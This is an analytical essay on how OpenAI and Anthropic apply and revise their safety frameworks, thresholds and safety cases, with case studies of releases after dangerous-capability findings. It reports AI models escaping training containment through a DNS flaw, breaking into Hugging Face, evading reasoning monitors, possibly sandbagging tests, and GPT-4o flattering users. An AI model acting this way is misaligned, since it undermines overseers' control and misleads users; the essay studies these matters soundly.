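OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed and that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase it. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

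The clause has a reasonable basis, since OpenAI's safeguards avert less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50 per cent. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards considerably and still be more protective than its rival. The condition that overall risk must not rise is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, and it does so when a rival's launch has given it the most reason not to delay.

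Developers can also loosen a framework by removing a threshold. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, with a critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, TheZvi accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

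### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, included a security standard meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed that standard by amending a footnote. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 eight days later, on 22 May.

The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees acting on their own. Anthropic later explained why in the policy's changelog. It was concerned that many people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model. For AI that automates research,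 it thought the main danger was sabotage inside the company by the AI itself.

These reasons are legitimate and address the substance of the standard, but they do not account for a thief publishing the stolen weights. That would give everyone a copy without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. Even a small number of potential thieves may be too many, because a theft cannot be undone.

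The timing is harder to defend. The argument for writing a standard in advance is that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to meet. Anthropic made the change eight days before the standard applied, when its staff presumably knew which parts would be difficult. The change might have been correct, but outsiders cannot tell a correction from a convenient exemption when it comes that late. A company could avoid this suspicion by applying changes that loosen a standard only from the model after next.

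### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, effective 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans and recommendations. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans regardless of what its rivals do, but it does not promise to follow the recommendations, which are for the whole industry, on its own.

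Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. A promise to pause even if others don't could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also said in a blog post that its hopes for the original policy had only partly come true.

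Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so neither covers a model that helps people make biological weapons but falls below that threshold.

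Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, but that is when a company is most tempted to release too early. It is also the situation that Anthropic's own argument describes. The policy therefore constrains Anthropic mainly when the company would lose little by delaying.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi thanked the company for announcing that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments in future. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. GovAI judged that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments that nobody would follow in practice, and that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic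 used its new freedom and how other companies reacted.

Both critics and defenders thus assume that Anthropic would not have kept the old pledge under pressure. If they are right, the pledge was a poor guide to what the company would do, and dropping it mainly made this visible. But a pledge can also change behaviour before a release decision, because staff who expect to be held to it start work on safeguards sooner. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect.

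Anthropic hopes to preserve the effect with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. One goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress, and it says they are not hard commitments.

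Anthropic has also held back without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei, the chief executive, called the delays costly and said that no security or safety problem had prompted the change to training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Executives may therefore be overestimating the cost of a delay, though one day's share price is weak evidence. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company can end them when it chooses.

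### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a warning in advance. The company added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and redefined it in April and July 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

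Under the July text, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. For example, if computing power and training methods each improved threefold a year, effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

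The July revision also excludes a case that the earlier wording left open, in which AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress slow by the same amount, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend could simply continue. That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also lets a company depend heavily on AI to do research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress does not speed up.

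METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the threshold. The estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole and compares the new pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR's range was also wide enough for two honest executives to reach opposite conclusions. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written news item that cites the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its shares began trading.

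A company can revise its thresholds without trying to evade them, because thresholds for skills that no model yet has are guesses. If it never corrected them, it would end up watching for the wrong things. To tell correction from evasion, it helps to check whether revisions tend to tighten or loosen the rules, and how close the company's best model was to the threshold at the time.

### Safety cases

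When developers rely on thresholds alone, evaluators usually have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify developing a model as well as deploying it.

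OpenAI adopted the wider use of safety cases in a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and now requires one before training continues. The case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice quickly if it did, and that staff could then stop it in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, and the run should wait if the evidence for any claim is missing. With a threshold alone, the same gap would let the run continue, because nobody would have shown that the model was dangerous.

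OpenAI had begun to reverse the burden of proof in August, when it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on hold until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the activity it covered. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took.

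The new approach has clearly slowed OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it constrains the company's decisions. OpenAI cites the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back until it meets the standard. It is less clear that the arguments are sound. The model that got online during training on 20 September used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Any argument that the run was safe because the model was offline would have been wrong that day. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

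The incident also tested an August rule that required staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September, they stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone still has to decide to give that instruction.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. AI companies face the same temptation, because the staff who write a safety case usually want the model to be released. A regulator can reject a safety case in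 nuclear power and aviation, whereas OpenAI makes the final judgement itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how complicated such an argument can become. It divides its case about sabotage by AI into eight main claims, such as the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An argument that needed eight independent claims to be true, each with a 95 per cent chance, would hold only 66 per cent of the time. Anthropic's claims partly back each other up, so one can fail without the whole argument failing, and the true figure could be much higher. But the claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so readers cannot calculate that figure, and two readers may come away with very different estimates of the danger.

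Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Such a review may catch errors, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude would deceive the company. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, those systems might manipulate the evidence.

### Evaluators from outside, inside the company

An outside evaluator could make these arguments easier to trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He first proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Diario TI reports that Amodei modelled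 the idea on bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

An embedded evaluator can see models before release, watch how staff use them internally, and ask about tests whose results never appeared in a report. They also do not depend on the company's managers to pass a warning upwards, but the arrangement gives them no power to stop a launch.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came closest to producing a result so far. The findings surprised METR's researchers, as good access should sometimes do, but the public still can't check much of the conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions.

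A company can give outsiders access and still ignore their warnings, even when they have legal powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An evaluator who can only advise may have even less influence, unless the company has agreed to answer each warning in writing or the evaluator is free to publish it.

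Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to be independent. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and Anthropic says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The trust must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The same independence criteria would be sensible for embedded evaluators, who work alongside the people they assess and may come to share their views.

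Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since set out principles for legislation. He concedes that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's more basic premise that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If he is right, better procedures would help but not suffice.

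Amodei wants the law to require more than his company, Anthropic, does voluntarily, and the gap is largest for AI that helps build its successor. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, 14 days is about an eighth of the doubling time, while 60 to 90 days is between a half and four fifths of it. Evaluators can run a set of tests in 14 days, but that is probably too little time to build a safeguard against what they find.

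## What did developers do when tests showed a dangerous capability?

Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide at least five times what to do with a new model whose tests showed a dangerous capability or could not rule one out. They released four of the models to the public, three of them with extra safeguards, and limited the fifth to selected partners.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

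In February 2025, shortly before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a controlled trial suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's frontier red team, which looks for the most dangerous things a new model can do, went through the data for hours and still couldn't tell whether the model was safe, according to TIME (2026). Anthropic held the release for ten days, until it was satisfied.

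Such trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design Anthropic was using by July of that year. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

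Results from groups this small are very uncertain. Suppose each group has nine people, scores within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, and the group with Claude scores 25 points higher on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 5 to 45 points, so the model could be anything from little better than a search engine to a serious danger. An alarming result from one such trial is a good reason to investigate further, as Anthropic did.

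Ten days is a short delay, but TIME writes that it felt like an eternity to Anthropic, which was racing its rivals.

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to need them. This is a rare documented case of a developer acting on a capability trend before any model had reached the threshold.

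### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

The preparation became useful about three months later, when Anthropic could not clear a new model, Claude Opus 4. The model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025) that people using it in uplift trials did significantly better than people using Google search or earlier models.

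Kaplan said only that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, which was enough to require stricter safeguards under the company's rules. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needed them unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted to keep the lighter safeguards, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it was on the Thiokol engineers who advised against launching. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and could return to the lighter safeguards if further tests cleared the model.

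Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Other AI systems, called classifiers, scanned users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. The company banned users who kept trying to get around the safeguards and paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. By the launch they had found one. Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000. The company also tightened security against theft of the model, though it still considered itself vulnerable to hackers working for a state.

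Commercial pressure influenced how Anthropic designed these safeguards. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not want to affect customers. The company focused the classifiers on weapons that could cause a pandemic and did not try to block every question about less destructive ones. Narrow safeguards annoy fewer legitimate users, but they depend on the company choosing correctly what to block. Kaplan later told TIME that it had been "naive" to expect to find clear lines between danger and safety.

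Neither Kaplan nor Anthropic mentioned any delay to the launch. If there was none, the early start on safeguards probably explains much of that. But Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch, so it may have been ready on time partly because the standard required less.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking skills, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

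In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview independently found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It found thousands in the weeks before its announcement, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The system card also covers two standard sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and CyberGym, and a test on the Firefox browser.

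The reported flaws are stronger evidence than a trial with nine people in a group, because the maintainers of OpenBSD can check whether a flaw exists, whatever they think of Anthropic's motives. The public could not check most of the findings at the time, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the UK AI Security Institute tested the model separately and found it well ahead of the earlier trend.

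None of Anthropic's written rules required the decision. The company states in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking, and it judged the catastrophic risks that the policy does cover to be low. Executives therefore chose the strictest response to any of the five findings at their own discretion. They acted on a danger that the policy did not cover, but no rule would have stopped them from deciding otherwise.

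The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic had given its own staff access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of how the model behaved. This was the first time the company had held such a review before internal use.

Anthropic lost sales by withholding the model, and it committed up to $100 million in free use of it to the partners, DataNorth reports. In return, it could show its most capable model to large organisations that might become customers for the next one.

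### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI had only preliminary results when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical hacking skills in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and spent the next three and a half weeks testing.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But a model may have seen known flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In other tests, experts watched it build an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating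 system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

One way to reach that level is to produce working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published examples come from only a browser and an operating system, but OpenAI still raised the rating. It may have had unpublished evidence or chosen to be cautious.

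OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Some organisations in its Daybreak cybersecurity programme got access first, and most paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only a small group of testers would be able to use the most advanced hacking features at first. Users on the free and cheapest paid plans would not get the model, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. This may have had more to do with computing costs than with safety.

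For everyone else, the safety of the launch depended mainly on whether Astra would refuse to help attackers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59 per cent chance of getting help at least once. OpenAI's classifiers and its stricter rules for suspicious accounts are meant to catch people who persist, so the actual risk should be lower. OpenAI did not publish a figure for all these protections combined in that announcement.

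OpenAI writes that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. The capability finding explains only some of this delay. A two-week pause in training followed an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that incident, OpenAI might have delayed Astra less in response to the finding.

In April, Anthropic offered its model to a limited set of partners. Five months later, OpenAI offered a restricted version of Astra to millions of paying customers, although the two companies described their models' abilities in similar terms. Both models could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without help. Better safeguards could justify OpenAI's wider release, and defenders had also had five months to repair flaws. But OpenAI was also launching the successor to a flagship model that was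 more than a year old, so it had a strong commercial reason to believe that the safeguards were good enough.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model reached the critical level for hacking and the high level for biology. It was also OpenAI's "first externally released model" to reach the high level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines that level as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

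This time OpenAI determined that the model had reached the level, rather than writing only that it could not rule the capability out. It based this partly on five tests of research work. In one, the model had to find out why real experiments at OpenAI had failed. In another, it had to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy. thezvi describes the improvement on this second test as a huge jump. He doubts that the five tests give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with staff's experience of using the model.

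Restricting public access does little about this danger, because it arises mainly where the model helps to build its successors. OpenAI's system card describes how a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments while doing work that looks ordinary and causes no immediate harm. The company therefore expanded its monitoring and tightened containment of internal training and testing. But the card also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. In thezvi's view, the safeguards "are not nothing" but would probably fail when it mattered most.

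OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to wait. Bloomberg (2026) reported on the day of the launch that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic's shares were to start trading within days. OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra nearly two months earlier because of how it behaved. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised prices 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's and a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. Neither OpenAI nor Bloomberg reported that the self-improvement finding had delayed the release.

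### The gap that SecureBio found

SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It reports preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions of the model |
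| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The tests did not show a clear increase in biological ability. The model scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra; the human expert baseline was about 22 per cent. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two of the other knowledge tests. But a separate evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology, according to thezvi. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. If he is right, the scores understate its ability, but differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement.

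The most important finding was that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help users evade the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to customers' orders. In SecureBio's test, the version it received in October refused only 2.1 per cent of such requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them even with the classifiers switched off. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but a user could apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

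With the classifiers on, the model had refused every request throughout, so ordinary users' requests would probably have been blocked even without the fix. But a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. Suppose the classifiers miss 1 dangerous request in 100. Almost 1 in 100 then succeeds if the model itself refuses almost none of the missed requests, but only about 1 in 1,000 if it refuses 90 per cent of them.

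OpenAI plainly heeded this process warning, since it supplied the new version within a week. But the conditions were very favourable, because SecureBio could show a precise, repeatable result and contact OpenAI directly, and a fix was possible before the launch. The case does not show what OpenAI would have done if the fix had taken three months.

This case does show the value of outside testing. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version with a serious gap 22 days before the launch, and SecureBio found the gap in only four days. OpenAI's staff might have found it themselves, since the company reported finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak.

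### Safeguards or withholding?

Developers usually responded to these findings by adding safeguards and releasing the model.

| Model | How sure the developer was | Who got the model | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unsure, then satisfied that it was safe | General public | 10 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the danger | General public, with stricter safeguards | None |
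| Claude Mythos Preview | Had shown the skill on real software | Selected partners | No general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out the skill, then demonstrated it | Most paying customers, with hacking help restricted | Several weeks, partly because of an incident |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Determined that it had reached the level | Paying customers, with more monitoring | None |

Mythos Preview comes closest to a case where a capability finding permanently stopped a release. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available, but it was already working on safeguards for later models that it did plan to release generally. By November it was selling Claude Fable 5.2, which according to thezvi matched GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's index of overall capability. Anthropic therefore appears to have postponed the general sale of highly capable models rather than abandoned it, although an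 overall score does not show how well Fable 5.2 hacks or how much of that skill its safeguards block.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. Many people criticised the decision as overcautious, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released the full model that November.

Adding safeguards and releasing the model still counts as heeding a warning, because the warning changed the decision, and it can be the best response. In the earlier worked example, where a warning meant a 17 per cent chance of a harm costing 100, delay had an expected cost of about 13.5. If safeguards costing 3 avert 80 per cent of the harm without delaying the launch, the expected cost is only 6.5. If they avert just 30 per cent, the expected cost is 15.2, and delay is better. Release is better only if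 the safeguards avert more than about 40 per cent of the harm.

The argument therefore shifts from the model's capability to its safeguards, where the evidence is weaker. A working attack on a browser proves that a model can hack, but no similar demonstration can prove that safeguards will hold, because testers can only report the jailbreaks they have tried. The developer also decides whether the safeguards are good enough, usually shortly before a launch it has already planned. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase from its own framework.

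The delays were also short, lasting ten days or a few weeks for models that would be sold for months. These cases show that developers will accept small setbacks after a capability warning, and Mythos Preview suggests that one of them will sometimes accept a larger one. None of the cases shows a developer withholding a finished model for a long time while a close rival sold an equally capable one.

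### Do companies gain from warning about their own models?

Critics suspect that developers exaggerate dangers because a dangerous model sounds impressive. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would burden smaller companies, TIME reports. Sacks had his own interests, since he served a government that wanted lighter regulation and was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. But there are other grounds for suspicion, because a company raising money benefits from stressing both its concern for safety and the power of its AI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters both that safety had to become the company's top priority and that it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era", according to Gulf News. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most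 tasks.

An announcement that a model is dangerous is weak evidence of caution, because a company that wanted attention would make it about as readily as one that was worried. Actions that hurt the company's business are better evidence. A company that only wanted attention would be less likely to forgo sales of its best model or accept safeguards that interrupt legitimate customers, as OpenAI warned that Astra's would.

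The objection also fits some of the cases badly. TIME reported the ten-day hold on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13 months after it happened, a long delay if the company's aim was publicity. But the account comes from Anthropic's own staff, who gave it when the company was considering a sale of shares. TIME discloses that its owner is the chief executive of Salesforce, an Anthropic investor.

OpenAI seems to have had the opposite incentive with GPT-6.2 Astra. Hacking skill is a selling point for customers who defend networks, but a model that speeds up AI research mostly invites questions from regulators. OpenAI opened its launch post with better slides, cleaner code and lower prices, and left the self-improvement finding to the system card. According to thezvi, it also changed the card's wording on launch day so that AI self-improvement sounded like something that might happen one day rather than something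 that was coming.

A company can profit from calling its model powerful, but exaggeration is harder to sustain when others can test the model. Outside evaluators have confirmed much of what the companies claimed about their models' hacking abilities, and software makers can check the flaws that the models found.

The companies or their staff disclosed all five cases, so cases in which warnings were overridden may be missing. This makes the count less reliable than the account of any single case. All five cases also come from two American developers, and other developers may not have received such warnings at all. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial at Anthropic but none at the six other companies it covered, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. A developer that doesn't run such a trial has no result from it to consider when deciding whether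 to delay a launch.

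## What happened to internal warnings about behaviour, testing and security?

Developers usually responded to a dangerous capability by adding safeguards. They responded less consistently to warnings about behaviour, testing and security in five cases between 2024 and 2026. Four of these cases were at OpenAI alone, and one was at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists uncovered three of the five through anonymous sources. Employees have more reason to tell a reporter about a warning that managers ignored than about one they acted on, so the record may make the companies look worse than they were.

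### One week to test GPT-4o, 2024

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Evaluators completed the tests in one week, although employees complained. The Post also reported that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun.

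Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with company leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities.

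The fallback was a sensible response to a process warning, because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its date. But OpenAI would know to use it only if the rushed tests caught the danger. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, and full tests would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but rushed tests only 60 per cent. Rushing would then double the chance of releasing a dangerous model, from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent.

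Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and the Washington Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed. They complained about how OpenAI would treat later models. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products".

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users, 2025

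On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch.

Before the launch, the standard tests of the model's behaviour had looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these impressions but launched it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

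The A/B test was poor evidence against this fault, because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose an executive who has heard from the testers thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the update is too sycophantic. If users like 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 70 per cent of sound ones, a favourable result should raise that estimate to about 36 per cent. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, which may have caused both the fault and the favourable result.

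In fairness to the executives, the testers had not identified sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and pointing to users' reactions is a reasonable answer to that complaint. The larger failure was that the launch review included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk for some time.

OpenAI could also reverse the decision quickly. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began a rollback to the old version, which took about 24 hours. A company that can undo a launch this easily can more safely release on weaker evidence, although the rollback did not help anyone who had already taken bad advice from the model.

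Until then, OpenAI had used tests of deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) mainly to track progress rather than to block launches directly. After the reversal, it promised to let behaviour problems stop a launch, even when the only evidence was an impression and the user data looked good.

### The emails about monitoring, 2026

Two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026). They had seen messages from the employees, who said that OpenAI introduced no further security measures in response.

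The article, which DT Next also carried, reports that employees had raised similar concerns for months and felt that OpenAI dismissed them or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, replied that OpenAI takes all such concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and recognises "a need to move faster" on security. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

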